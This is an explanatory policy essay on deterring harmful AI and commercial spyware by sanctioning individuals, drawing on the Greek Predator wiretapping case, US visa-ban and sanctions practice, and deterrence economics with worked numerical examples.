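# Targeting individuals rather than technologies to deter dangerous uses of AI

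## People, companies, nationalities and technologies: what can be targeted

Targeting individuals means penalizing the particular people who build, sell or use harmful artificial intelligence (AI) systems, with measures such as visa bans, asset freezes, exclusion from a profession and limits on where a researcher may work. Governments have more often tried to prevent dangerous uses of AI by controlling the technology, including chips, software and trained models. They have tried both approaches against commercial spyware, phone-hacking software that private firms sell mostly to governments. Much of the evidence on penalties against individuals comes from that trade.

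### From a developer to a journalist's phone

A Greek case contains most of the links in such a chain. Intellexa, a firm founded by the former Israeli intelligence officer Tal Dilian, makes Predator, spyware that gives its operator covert access to a phone's microphone, camera, contacts and files. Yiannis Lavranos owned the Greek security firm that bought Predator. Someone then used it to target 87 prominent people, according to *Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping scandal* (2026), a report by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists.

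One of the targets was the financial journalist Thanasis Koukakis, whose phone Greece's intelligence service, the EYP, was already tapping by conventional means. *Greece*, by the press-freedom monitoring group MFRR, reports that the EYP ended the tap the same day he asked the communications regulator whether anyone was wiretapping him, and that the Predator surveillance began at once and ran for about two months. The government admits the wiretap but denies that the state bought or used Predator. *Predator Spyware Case Reopening Sought After Founder's Israeli Court Admission* (Carassava, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a lawyer for the victims cited an Israeli court filing in which Dilian says he sold the system to the Greek authorities.

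The developer is the person or company that builds an AI system or spyware product, in this case Intellexa. The deployer is whoever uses the product on others, in this case the agency or firm that targeted Koukakis's phone with Predator. The deployer's identity is still in dispute.

A government could step in at every link in the spyware supply chain. It could restrict the sale of zero-day exploits, which attack software flaws that the manufacturer does not yet know about. Spyware firms are major customers for these exploits. A government could also require an export licence for the spyware. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement that aligns national export controls, have adopted controls on intrusion tools, though the law professor Fidler (2024), in *Sanctions for Spyware*, judges that they largely failed to curb the market. Finally, a government could act against the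 supplier, as the US Commerce Department did when it put Cytrox, which supplied the Predator spyware, on its Entity List. Nobody may send US-controlled goods or technology to the organisations and people on that list without a licence.

It could also act against the people in charge. In 2024 the US government sanctioned Dilian, his business partner Sara Hamou and the executive Felix Bitzios. On 26 February 2026 an Athens court convicted all three and Lavranos of unlawfully accessing information systems and violating the privacy of communications. Human Rights Watch's *Greek Court Finds Spyware Executives Guilty* (2026) reports sentences of 126 years each, capped at eight because the charges were misdemeanours. The court suspended the sentences pending appeal.

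The last link is the official who orders the surveillance, and Greek prosecutors have not held any such official responsible. The head of the EYP and a senior aide to the prime minister lost their posts, but in 2024 Supreme Court prosecutors cleared state officials of responsibility. In November 2026 the Supreme Court prosecutor shelved the case again, less than a month before the four businesspeople's appeal was due to start (Μουστάκα, 2026, *Στο αρχείο και πάλι η υπόθεση των υποκλοπών*, Ta Nea). Eight victims are suing Intellexa and people they link to it for €1 million each (*Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages*, The Straits Times, 2026).

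*Mapping AI Policy*, a 2026 legal primer, lists seven groups of actors who can contribute to harm from a face-recognition system or a large AI model: chip designers and manufacturers, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, application deployers, enabling platforms and end users. Advanced chip makers are easy to supervise because there are very few of them, but a restriction on chips applies to medical research as well as weapons work. A government that acts closer to the end user can restrict the harmful use alone, but to do so through the courts it needs a defendant it can identify and reach.

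### Four kinds of target

At any of these links, a government can target an item, an organisation, a named person selected for their conduct, or a class of people selected by nationality.

An item control covers any item that meets a technical definition, whoever holds it. US export rules, for example, list certain "neural computers". Such definitions are hard to write. Fidler describes years of argument over how to word the spyware controls so that they would cover harmful tools without discouraging security research, and the US rules still do not count using software through the cloud as exporting it. Item controls are also weaker where exporters can operate from a country with looser rules. Amnesty International's *Europe* (2025) points out that First Wap, a phone-tracking company with European founders, operates from Indonesia, which has fewer restrictions on exporting surveillance technology.

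Controls on a company or agency apply whatever it tries to buy. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip firm that the US Commerce Department added to the Entity List for allegedly trying to acquire US items to support China's military modernisation. Such controls burden all employees, including those who had no part in the conduct, while the people who run the company may be able to continue under another name. *Intellexa's Global Corporate Web*, a report by the threat-intelligence firm Recorded Future, describes how the makers of the Predator spyware are surrounded by front companies and unwitting directors, which obstructs both sanctions and attribution.

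Targeting a named person for their conduct requires a claim about what they did. Dilian is on the US sanctions list because of his role in a spyware business, while another retired officer of the same Israeli unit is not. The evidence can be hard to assemble. Fidler notes that investigators may establish that a journalist died and had spyware on their phone without being able to show that the spyware contributed to the death. The government of the day also decides which conduct justifies targeting someone. In December 2025 the US State Department announced visa bans on five people, including the former European commissioner Thierry Breton, whom Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused of organising efforts to make American platforms suppress American viewpoints (Cyprus Mail, *US targets former EU commissioner, activists with visa bans over alleged censorship*, 2025). Formally, the bans targeted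 conduct, like the measures against spyware executives, although many Europeans would regard that conduct as ordinary regulation.

A passport is enough to apply a rule based on nationality, such as a country-wide entry ban. In the blog post *What Really Needs a Pause*, akmaier objects to a June 2026 US directive on two models from the AI company Anthropic on the grounds that it excludes people by nationality.

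### Conduct and nationality

The last two kinds of measure are easy to confuse because both apply to people, often at the same border and under the same statute. The US Immigration and Nationality Act lets the Secretary of State exclude an individual whose entry would probably damage foreign policy, and it separately lets the President suspend the entry of whole classes of foreigners. Journalists call both "visa bans". The difference is even harder to see when a government does not publish the names, because the public cannot check why it chose those people.

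Some measures target both conduct and status. In April 2024 the US imposed visa restrictions on 13 people who were either in the spyware trade or immediate relatives of people in it (Paganini 2024, *U.S. Gov imposed Visa restrictions on 13 individuals linked to commercial spyware*), so a relative could be restricted for kinship alone. The "U.S. person" rules in US export law combine the two differently. They forbid citizens, permanent residents and US companies from supporting certain foreign projects, so legal status determines who must follow the rules, but people break them only through their conduct. The rules can still deter because an engineer who declines such a project suffers no penalty.

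A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose a person stands to gain *G* from a harmful act and to lose *L* from a penalty. Let *p*₁ be the chance of the penalty for someone who commits the act and *p*₀ the chance for someone who does not. The penalty gives a reason to refrain only if

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *L* > *G*.

With a well-aimed personal sanction, a careful researcher's chance of being penalised (*p*₀) is close to zero, so the deterrent is roughly a reckless researcher's chance of being penalised (*p*₁) times the size of the penalty. A 30 per cent chance of losing €10 million, for example, is an expected loss of €3 million. A ban on everyone of a given nationality makes *p*₁ and *p*₀ equal. The deterrent is then zero, however severe the ban, because nobody can avoid the loss by behaving better. Carelessly listing individuals also weakens the deterrent, though less, because each mistaken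 designation raises *p*₀.

Nationality rules can still keep a technology or a place out of some people's reach, and they can put pressure on a foreign government. The US Supreme Court considered a rule with the second purpose in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), a challenge to a proclamation that restricted entry from several countries. The opinion, as extracted in Open Casebook's *Inadmissibility*, describes restrictions tailored to each country to encourage its cooperation with US vetting. The challengers objected that nationality alone does not make a person a security risk, but the Court upheld the proclamation. Both positions are compatible with the arithmetic above, since the proclamation restricted travellers in order to change the behaviour of governments.

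### Deterrence, incapacitation and signalling

A penalty on a named person can reduce harm in several ways, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

Specific deterrence means that a person who has been punished stops for fear of being punished again. For example, a sanctioned spyware executive might leave the trade because a second round of sanctions would also close the accounts of a new business.

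General deterrence means that people refrain from an act because they know someone else was punished for it, as when an engineer turns down a job at a spyware vendor after reading about its founder's punishment.

Incapacitation makes the punished person less able to continue, whether or not they want to. For example, a vendor who wants to carry on is incapacitated if they can no longer find a bank to process their payments for new exploits.

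Signalling means using a penalty to declare publicly that some conduct is unacceptable. For example, Biersteker and Bergeijk write in *On target* that the European Union's sanctions on Iran were partly a message to allies who might otherwise have used military force.

Scholars of international sanctions have a parallel vocabulary. Bernatskyi (2026) restates the usual model, in which sanctions coerce a change in behaviour, constrain the target or signal wrongdoing. *Hard Targets* (Herbert and Bird, 2023) applies the same three purposes to sanctions on criminal actors. Coercion through a threat of worse to come is close to specific deterrence, and constraint is close to incapacitation. General deterrence comes under signalling, because the audiences include other people tempted by the same conduct.

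One measure can serve several purposes. Biersteker and Bergeijk give the example of an asset freeze that presses an individual to stop financing terrorism and also deprives the group of the money. A measure can still constrain a target that will not change its behavior. The sanctions scholar Thomas Biersteker told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that sanctions on al Qaeda were largely meant to constrain the group rather than persuade it. Studying whether al Qaeda's leaders had reformed would therefore not show whether the sanctions had achieved their main purpose.

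Fear of punishment can also change how people do something without stopping them. Lighthouse Reports' *Surveillance Secrets* describes an undercover reporter's meeting with First Wap's sales director, Günther Rudolph, at a surveillance trade fair in Prague in June 2025. The reporter asked him to supply phone tracking to a mining company whose owner was under sanctions and wanted to watch environmental protesters. Rudolph said that he could go to prison for arranging the sale, and that the firm therefore put such deals through its Jakarta office. The next day, the discussion turned to a new shell company that would hide the connection. First Wap later said that there had been misunderstandings and that its staff were speaking only of technical feasibility. If the reporters' account is right, Rudolph knew he could be punished, believed the threat, and responded by rerouting the deal.

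### The levers

Measures against named people differ most in the proof they require. The table describes US practice, but professional bans and prosecutions work in broadly similar ways in many countries.

| Lever | Who decides | What proof | What the target loses | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa ban | The Secretary of State | "Reasonable ground to believe" that entry could seriously harm foreign policy | Entry to the country, sometimes for close family too | The State Department lifts it at its discretion |
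| Asset freeze | The President, in practice through the Treasury | "Credible evidence" of human rights abuse or corruption, under the Magnitsky law | Property and payments within US reach, and usually entry | The target petitions successfully, or the President ends it |
| Professional ban | A licensing body, a procurement agency or a court | Varies; often a conviction or a formal finding of misconduct | Contracts, a licence or a regulated job | The term runs out, unless the ban is for life |
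| Limits on work and travel | The Commerce Department | A judgement that the activity "could involve" a prohibited end use | Freedom to help certain projects without a licence | The department grants a licence or changes the rule |
| Criminal prosecution | A prosecutor charges and a court decides | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | Liberty, money and much freedom of movement | Acquittal, a successful appeal or the end of the sentence |

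According to NAFSA, an association of international educators, the statutory visa standard concerns the possible consequences of a person's entry or activities, so the Secretary of State need not prove a past offence. Fortune (2024) reported that the State Department's 2024 spyware policy also covered people who facilitate misuse or profit from it. Officials said they would decide case by case and declined to state the threshold, according to Axios' *Biden admin to restrict visas for individuals abusing commercial spyware* (2024). Investors therefore have to guess what conduct would lead to a restriction.

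Just Security's *The Khashoggi Ban and What It Does and Doesn't Mean* argues that an asset freeze is the heavier penalty for anyone with money in Western banks, because it shuts them out of much of the international financial system. The "credible evidence" standard comes from the U.S. Code. The law applies to foreign persons and has been permanent since 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Human Rights and Anti-Corruption Sanctions* (2026).

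Specific deterrence depends heavily on the last column, since a target who can never get off a list has little reason to reform. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) says the ultimate goal of sanctions is to change behaviour, and it accepts requests for removal based on such change. According to the law firm Troutman's *From Designation to Delisting* (2026), a petitioner must show that the original basis was insufficient or that circumstances have materially changed. The President can also end Magnitsky sanctions because national security interests favour it, according to Legis1, a legislative news service, and removal for that reason doesn't show that the person has changed.

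On professional bans, Packin and Jabotinsky (2024, American University Law Review) distinguish banning from blacklisting. A ban bars a person from one activity, while a blacklist can harm a person beyond its legal terms because banks and customers may avoid them altogether.

Limits on people's work can apply where no item control does. CSET points out that the "U.S. person" rules apply even when the technology is foreign, open source or widely available, because the government is regulating the person's activity. In October 2022 the Commerce Department used the rules to stop Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence.

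This comparison covers prosecution only where it helps explain the other four tools, mainly on the question of proof. A sanctions office can act within months, against someone abroad, on evidence that no judge has tested, while the Greek convictions came nearly four years after the scandal broke. But those convictions carry consequences that a US listing does not. John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that helped document the Predator attacks, told The Record that a prison sentence from a European court exposes a person to extradition from many countries and makes banks unwilling to accept them as customers.

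## The case for targeting individuals, premise by premise

The penalties in the table above rest on a common argument. Particular people have to build, sell or operate a harmful system. A government can threaten those people with enough harm that some of them refuse, and the work then stalls because nobody takes their place. Anyone who accepts this argument accepts five premises:

1. Harmful systems depend on a few identifiable people.
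2. Those people have money, travel or careers within the sanctioning state's reach.
3. Punishment is likely and visible enough to affect their choices beforehand.
4. People who withdraw are hard to replace.
5. A company absorbs a fine as a cost, while a person cannot pass on a ban.

A government can do without some of these premises, depending on its goal. Incapacitation does not require the developer to foresee the penalty. A vendor suffers when its only exploit developer loses access to a bank, provided it cannot simply hire another. The last premise matters only when choosing between penalising people and penalising their employer.

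### The economics of taking the job

Most economic work on deterrence starts from a model by the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that dates from 1968, assumes that a person commits an offence if they expect more satisfaction from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. Offenders need no special psychology in this model, only different costs and benefits. The expected satisfaction from an offence is

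*EU* = *p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*),

where *Y* is what the offender gains, *f* is the punishment expressed as a sum of money, *p* is the chance of receiving it, and *U* converts money into satisfaction. Raising *p* or *f* reduces offending. So does raising the income a person can earn lawfully.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an engineer can earn $400,000 a year at a spyware vendor or $250,000 elsewhere, and would lose $2 million in savings and future earnings if the US put them on a sanctions list. The engineer takes the vendor's job if the extra $150,000 is more than $2 million times the chance of being listed that year.

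| Pay elsewhere | Extra pay at the vendor | Chance of listing | Expected cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | $150,000 | 3% | $60,000 | Takes the job |
| $250,000 | $150,000 | 10% | $200,000 | Refuses |
| $350,000 | $50,000 | 3% | $60,000 | Refuses |

The break-even chance of a listing is 7.5 per cent when the other job pays $250,000 and 2.5 per cent when it pays $350,000. A government could therefore get an engineer to refuse the vendor's job either by tripling the risk of a listing or by helping lawful employers pay $100,000 more. The higher pay would also go to engineers who would never have worked for the vendor, a drawback not shown in the table.

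The example assumes that the engineer knows the odds and is indifferent to risk. Becker shows that a percentage increase in the penalty deters someone who dislikes risk more than an equal percentage increase in its probability, and that the reverse is true for someone who enjoys risk. An engineer with a mortgage and a good reputation probably dislikes risk more than the average burglar does, so the size of the penalty may matter more for engineers than it does in studies of street crime.

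### Harmful systems depend on a few identifiable people

The Predator case supports this premise for the people who sold the product, whom Greek prosecutors could name, but not for whoever ordered the surveillance.

Identifying the individuals responsible is even harder in large organisations. *Corporate Crime and Deterrence*, a law review article on when companies should be criminally liable, notes that individual wrongdoers are difficult to identify in decentralised organisations and argues that liability for the whole organisation matters most there. A big AI company is one of these organisations. Hundreds of people may contribute to one model, and most of them will have had no say in who later uses it or for what.

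A sanctioning state does not have to find them all, though, only the people who made the decision or without whom the work would stop. The legal scholars Packin and Jabotinsky cite research on corporate crime that recommends penalizing both a company and the people who make decisions on its behalf. A small vendor with one founder has few such people.

Identifying the people responsible for misconduct in a larger firm usually takes help from inside it. Arlen and Kornhauser (2022), in *Battle for our Souls*, argue that governments acting alone detect misconduct too rarely to deter it through individual liability. They would hold companies liable for all their employees' misconduct, with rules that reward a firm for reporting what its staff did and cooperating fully. That works where the leadership would rather report a guilty employee than have the company pay. It does little against a firm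 whose main business is the harmful product, because the people who would have to report the offenders are the offenders themselves.

### They have something within reach

Suppose the engineer in the example banks, lives and works entirely in a country that ignores US sanctions, so that being listed would cost them only $100,000. Even if they were certain to be listed, the $150,000 in extra pay would exceed that loss, so better detection would not deter them.

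Banks may refuse to deal with a listed person at all, and Packin and Jabotinsky add that insurers, accountants and law firms also screen prospective clients against blacklists. Governments also act on others' blacklists. In June 2000 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, blacklisted several jurisdictions, and a month later the US Treasury's financial crimes unit issued advisories against the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and others. When the US Commerce Department put the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group on the Entity List, the firm's credit rating fell two notches. These examples concern jurisdictions and a company, though, and a person with a salary and a local bank account deals with fewer parties that care about a foreign list.

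People can also move to a country with looser rules. Packin and Jabotinsky argue that each additional government that adopts a common blacklist leaves fewer such countries to move to.

Becker observes that a prison sentence costs more to people who could earn more outside prison, and the same should hold for a ban on working or travelling. The threat of such a ban is therefore strongest for engineers with good prospects at Western companies, who had the least reason to join a spyware vendor anyway, and weakest for those with few such prospects. A penalty could drive out the first group and leave the vendor with staff whom no further threat from Washington would deter.

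### Punishment is likely and visible beforehand

Becker's model implies that if offenders are neutral towards risk, a government with a small enforcement budget should catch very few of them and punish those few very severely, because catching people is expensive and severe penalties are comparatively cheap to announce. Personal sanctions often follow this pattern. In the example, a 3 per cent chance of losing $6 million has an expected cost of $180,000, so it should deter the engineer about as well as a 10 per cent chance of losing $2 million, which has an expected cost of $200,000.

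Criminologists have found little support for that trade. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, a review of the evidence on crime, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters far more reliably than the severity of what follows. He relies on a handful of studies that isolate the threat of punishment from its other effects:

- California's "three strikes" law threatened people with two serious convictions with 25 years or more for a third. Their arrest rates were about 20 per cent lower than those of a comparable group with one strike, but the cost of the long sentences probably far exceeded the benefit.
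- In Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors sought much longer sentences for gun crimes by people with felony records. Researchers found no apparent effect on gun homicide.
- In Florida, young people face adult courts from their eighteenth birthday. Offending barely changed at that age.
- In a randomised trial, courts threatened people who had not paid their fines with a short but near-certain spell in jail. Many more paid.

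Nagin infers that the first increments of punishment deter and that later ones add little. This supports personal sanctions more than the slogan "certainty, not severity" suggests. Most people in the spyware trade have faced no personal penalty, so even a modest one could deter them if they expected to receive it. Making a sanctions listing twice as harsh probably would not deter people who don't expect to be listed.

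A severe penalty does not by itself make people expect to be caught. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) ran an experiment in which some participants enforced a rule and others could break it. Enforcers who chose higher penalties also chose to check more often, but potential offenders' beliefs about detection were essentially the same whatever the penalty.

Nagin breaks the certainty of punishment into a series of steps, each with its own probability. For spyware, someone has to find the infection, trace it to a vendor, name the responsible person and persuade a government to act. With illustrative chances of 50, 50, 40 and 30 per cent, the overall chance is 3 per cent, the same chance that failed to deter the engineer. If the government always acted once it had a name, the overall chance would rise to 10 per cent. But Nagin warns that equal improvements at different steps may not deter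 equally, and that the evidence for certainty's effect comes almost entirely from the risk of apprehension. By analogy, money spent on examining infected phones may deter more than money spent on drafting tougher sanctions.

Exposure may also hurt people before any government acts. Nagin uses the term "fear of arrest" for the informal consequences of being caught, such as censure from friends and family and the loss of social and economic standing, which may be far worse than the legal penalty. A software engineer whom journalists name as the author of a tool used against reporters could suffer many of these consequences without being listed. Exposure would matter less to someone whose friends and employers admire the work.

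Nagin describes a natural experiment that gives some reason for caution in applying findings about robbery and guns to this trade. In September 1944 German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force. Robbery rose sharply, while fraud changed less. Nagin thinks police deter mainly by being present where a crime might happen, and patrols are not present when someone sells phone-hacking software. Banks and licensing officials who see the transaction may be the nearest equivalent to a patrol.

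Sources disagree on how far regulators have pursued individuals for corporate wrongdoing. The advocacy group Better Markets (2025) criticises the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for settling with large corporations without seeking penalties against the responsible individuals. It cites an analysis of cases from 2005 to 2007 in which people at big firms fared better. Stanford Law School's *Corporate and Individual Liability in SEC Enforcement Actions*, which covers 2000 to 2014, found that individual executives, including chief executives, incurred severe penalties. Both claims can be true, because an agency can penalise some chief executives heavily and still settle most cases for a payment from the company alone.

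Publicity can partly make up for the low odds of punishment. *Enforcing Economic Sanctions by Tarnishing Corporate Reputations* argues that OFAC, the US sanctions office, deliberately makes prominent examples of firms, because managers fear reputational damage and judge risk by the cases they remember. A state could also warn people directly, since spyware founders and exploit brokers are a small group and officials know many of their names. In Boston's Operation Ceasefire, police called gang members to meetings and told them that any serious violence would bring every available legal penalty down on the group. Later evaluations of similar programmes in other cities replaced some very large early estimates of their effect with modest ones.

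### People who withdraw are hard to replace

An employer whose staff fear punishment can offer them more money. If the engineer in the example faces a 10 per cent chance of losing $2 million, an expected loss of $200,000, an offer above $450,000 makes the vendor attractive again. The penalty then acts as a tax on hiring. A vendor with 20 such engineers pays $4 million a year more than an employer whose staff run no such risk. A vendor with rich government customers might pay that and carry on.

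Personal liability can still shrink a workforce. In 2016 the UK introduced a regime that makes named senior managers in banks accountable for the areas they run, and Hickman (2024) lists retaining talented staff among the continuing debates about it. A bank regulator would see a loss of staff as an unwelcome side effect, but a government trying to deprive a spyware vendor of workers would intend it.

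AI agents weaken this premise, because they now do a good deal of programming that firms used to hire people for. If they let the vendor cut its team from 20 engineers to four, the yearly tax would fall from $4 million to $800,000, and there would be fewer engineers whom a government could scare off or who might leave and talk. Agents could also lower what engineers earn elsewhere. If the lawful job in the example paid $200,000 instead of $250,000, the vendor's job would be worth an extra $200,000, and the chance of listing needed to deter an engineer would rise from 7.5 to 10 per cent.

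The change also makes the vendor more vulnerable. Losing one of the four remaining engineers does more damage, unless agents can cover for the loss. The vendor also comes to depend on a supplier of agents that can close its account, unless it runs a model whose weights anyone can download.

AI agents are better substitutes for engineers than for the people who own the company, win an interior ministry's trust, sign the contract and open the bank account. The people the US sanctioned over the Predator spyware held these roles. As code becomes easier to produce, the case for targeting individuals applies less to engineers and more to owners, brokers and officials, whose contacts and legal authority are harder to automate.

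### A fine is a cost, and a ban is personal

Companies treat some penalties as an expense. Packin and Jabotinsky give the example of JPMorgan, which in December 2021 accepted a $200 million fine for letting staff do business over messaging apps, and they argue that breaking the rules remains rational as long as the profits cover the fines. Fines deter even less when they are unlikely to be imposed. Arlen and Kornhauser note that a $1 million fine with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being imposed has an expected cost of $1,000.

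Fining individuals may not deter them, because their employer may reimburse the fine. Whelan (2022), in *Reforming the European Commission's Enforcement of Cartel Law*, proposes fines and other administrative penalties for the managers who run price-fixing cartels and concedes that indemnification is the weakness of these penalties. He relies on stigma to address this, since the Commission already works to make cartels shameful and an employer cannot reimburse shame. An employer also cannot serve a travel ban for an employee. But it can pay the employee in advance for the risk of a ban, as the $450,000 offer does, so the premise holds only in a weaker form. The company cannot take over the ban, and compensating the employee for it may be expensive.

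Prison is the hardest penalty to pass on to someone else. Klawiter (2010) reports that Judge Douglas Ginsburg and law professor Joshua Wright studied antitrust penalties and recommended individual penalties, especially imprisonment, as the most effective.

Some of the best evidence that personal exposure changes conduct comes from nineteenth-century banking. New England states passed laws that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors. VoxEU's *Bankers' liability and risk-taking* illustrates the effect with a banker who has $100, marries a woman with $100 and puts $75 into his bank. If the bank failed, depositors could claim another $75 from a couple who married before the law, but only the banker's remaining $25 from a couple who married after it. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compares banks run by the two groups between 1867 and 1880. Banks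 whose managers married after the law borrowed more, were slower to recognise losses, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of the 1870s. The effects were largest for the bankers whose liability fell the most. These bankers knew that depositors could pursue them if the bank failed, whereas a spyware executive has much less reason to expect to be listed.

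A laboratory experiment gives a more mixed answer. In *The Effect of Sanction Target on Managers' Compliance with Regulations*, Huo and Sooy put 369 people into groups of three: a manager, a coworker and an investor. A rule required the manager to pass all the firm's profit to the investor, but the manager risked a fine only for keeping more than 20 per cent. In some groups only the manager could be fined, and in others the manager and coworker could be fined together. When only the manager was at risk, more managers passed on everything. When the coworker was at risk too, more managers kept exactly 20 per cent, apparently because they could tell themselves that they were protecting a colleague. The number who broke the rule outright was the same. Personal penalties improved the behaviour of people who were already inclined to comply, but a spyware ban is aimed at a different group. The manager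 also faced a fine in both versions, so the experiment does not test a corporate fine that leaves the manager untouched.

Managers subject to personal accountability say it has made them more cautious about risk. Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks and their senior figures* describes a survey of 60 senior managers at 25 institutions by UK Finance, the banking industry's trade association. UK Finance found less evidence of change among other staff, and the managers were reporting on their own conduct to a body that represents their industry.

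Systematic reviews find smaller effects than any of this would suggest. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, collected 265 studies and found few significant effects of punitive sanctions on either companies or individuals. Only regulatory policy, such as inspections and the inspecting agency's resources, had a consistent effect, and only in studies that measured individuals. That fits Nagin's conclusion, because inspections raise the chance of being caught. Schell-Busey (2016), in *What Works?*, a later analysis of 58 studies, found that regulatory policy was the only single measure that significantly deterred companies, though not in every type of study. Combinations of measures did so consistently. Arlen and Kornhauser reach a similar position from theory. They want individuals to face a substantial risk of conviction and companies to face penalties that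 remove their expected profit from the offence.

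## Visa bans

A visa ban is the easiest personal penalty for the US government to impose, because the State Department can do it without a court, a criminal charge or the Treasury staff who handle asset freezes. Bans on people in the technology industry usually rely on section 212(a)(3)(C) of the Immigration and Nationality Act, known as "3(C)". Since 2020 the department has applied such bans to staff of Chinese technology companies, spyware vendors, online scammers and European campaigners against hate speech.

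### How section 212(a)(3)(C) works

Congress created the section in 1990. Earlier governments had used its Cold War predecessor to keep out people with alleged Communist ties, according to *Shaming Without Naming* (2023), a study of unnamed visa bans by the American advocacy group Human Rights First. The current text therefore limits the Secretary of State's broad power to exclude foreigners on foreign policy grounds. The Secretary may not exclude someone for beliefs, statements or associations that would be lawful in the United States unless he personally determines that admitting the person would compromise a "compelling" foreign policy interest, and he must then notify four congressional committees. According to Norton Tooby's *Safe Havens*, a guide to immigration law, the legislators who negotiated the text meant "compelling" to be a significantly higher standard and wanted officials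 to use this override sparingly.

The legal standard of proof, a "reasonable ground to believe" that harm could follow, is low. But State Department officials told Human Rights First that they gather about as much evidence for a visa ban as for financial sanctions, because they want to be able to defend the ban in court. The section is easier to use in other ways, since officials need no other agency's agreement, can choose which conduct to penalise, and can act on conduct more than about five years old, which the Treasury usually does not.

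The ban also applies to people who don't need a visa. Nextgov's *State Department to levy visa restrictions on spyware abusers* (2024) noted that Israel, a major hub for spyware, is one of the countries whose citizens can make short visits without one. Madhani and Bajak's *Biden administration is rolling out policy to restrict visas* (2024) reported that officials told the Associated Press their spyware policy could apply to citizens of those countries too. The section makes a person inadmissible, so border officers can turn them away whether or not they hold a visa.

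US law keeps records of visa decisions confidential, and the section has no exception. Congress wrote an exception into a separate ban, section 7031(c) of its annual spending laws, which covers foreign officials involved in significant corruption or gross human rights violations. The State Department could use that ban to publicly bar a minister who ordered illegal phone-hacking, but not the executive who sold the software.

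The European Union and the United Kingdom publish the names of people on their sanctions lists, along with the reasons for listing them. An EU travel ban covers all 27 member states, although a state need not refuse entry to its own citizens. Both usually combine a travel ban with an asset freeze, which banks can't carry out without knowing the account owner's name. Human Rights First found that the United States is the only major jurisdiction with Magnitsky-style sanctions that sometimes uses visa bans on their own. European governments can also refuse entry under ordinary immigration law, usually without announcing the refusal as a sanction.

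### From Huawei to the Prince Group

In July 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced visa restrictions on certain employees of Huawei and other Chinese technology companies, which he accused of giving material support to governments that abuse human rights. He did not name the employees, so an engineer at Huawei could not tell whether the restrictions covered a few managers or everyone who had worked on surveillance equipment.

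The February 2024 visa policy on commercial spyware covers anyone involved in misusing such spyware against journalists, activists, dissidents and others. In *One small step for accountability*, the digital rights group Access Now describes the policy as an expansion of the 2021 "Khashoggi Ban", which applied only to people who pursued dissidents on behalf of a foreign government. The State Department first used the spyware policy in April 2024, on 13 unnamed people who were in the trade or related to someone in it. In Miller (2024), *Promoting Accountability for the Misuse of Commercial Spyware*, the department's spokesman announced a second round that September, but said only that it affected "multiple individuals".

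Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a similar policy on cybercrime in July 2026, during a visit to the Philippines. It covers people responsible for or complicit in online scams and sextortion (blackmail with sexual images). *State Department imposes visa restrictions on foreign cyber scammers* (Smalley, 2026) reports a US estimate that South-East Asian scam operations cost Americans $10 billion in 2024.

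On 21 September 2026 the State Department used the policy on 32 people and revoked any valid visas they held. Most had ties to the Prince Group, which the US government calls a transnational criminal organisation. The Treasury had already sanctioned 146 members and affiliates of the group in October 2025 and another 35 in June 2026. Since 2011 the department has automatically barred people whom the Treasury puts under financial sanctions, so the September action adds an entry ban only for those of the 32 who were not already on the Treasury's list. The public cannot tell how many that is, because the announcement, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' blog post *September 21, 2026* (2026), gives no names.

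### Targets who never travel to the United States

In July 2019 the State Department publicly barred Min Aung Hlaing, the commander of Myanmar's armed forces, from entering the United States over abuses against the Rohingya minority. A military spokesman said the ban did not matter to the generals, though it insulted the army's dignity. Min Aung Hlaing led a military coup in 2021.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Visa Sanctions* (Smith, Reitz and colleagues, 2021), a study by American University students for the State Department, rated visa bans least effective in four of its seven cases, including Myanmar, and mixed in two. The only clear success was Guyana, which has close ties to the United States and where other countries coordinated their sanctions with Washington. The ratings are rough because they rest partly on press coverage and on national human rights indices, which many things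 besides a visa ban can affect. Still, the pattern fits the logic of deterrence, since officials with few ties to the United States have little to lose from a ban.

For the same reason, a ban can hurt one person much more than another in the same country. The Sudanese activist Mutasim Ali told Human Rights First that few likely targets in Sudan care about visiting the United States. But he thought a 2019 ban on a former intelligence chief had an impact, because it was public and the man often visited the United States with his family.

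A spyware founder who sells to interior ministries and takes holidays in Europe probably resembles the generals, while a young programmer who hopes to work in California does not. CyberScoop's *Rubio restricts visas for sextortionists, cyber scammers* (2026) reports that cybercrime experts are similarly divided. Some doubt that visa restrictions affect criminals based overseas, while others think they can deter people who are considering cybercrime but want to travel freely. Visa bans will therefore probably do more to discourage recruits than to stop established owners.

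### An engineer whose child studies there

Paganini reports that the spyware policy also covers spouses and children of any age. This can deter people whom a ban on them alone would not deter.

The engineer from the earlier example could earn an extra $150,000 a year at a spyware vendor. If this engineer never visits the United States and would pay only $20,000 to keep the option, even a certain ban would not outweigh the extra pay. Now suppose the engineer has a daughter halfway through a degree at an American university and would pay $300,000 to let her finish. A ban that also covers family raises the possible loss to $320,000, and the engineer would refuse the job if the chance of a ban were above about 47 per cent. At a 10 per cent chance, the expected loss is only $32,000, so the engineer would still take the job.

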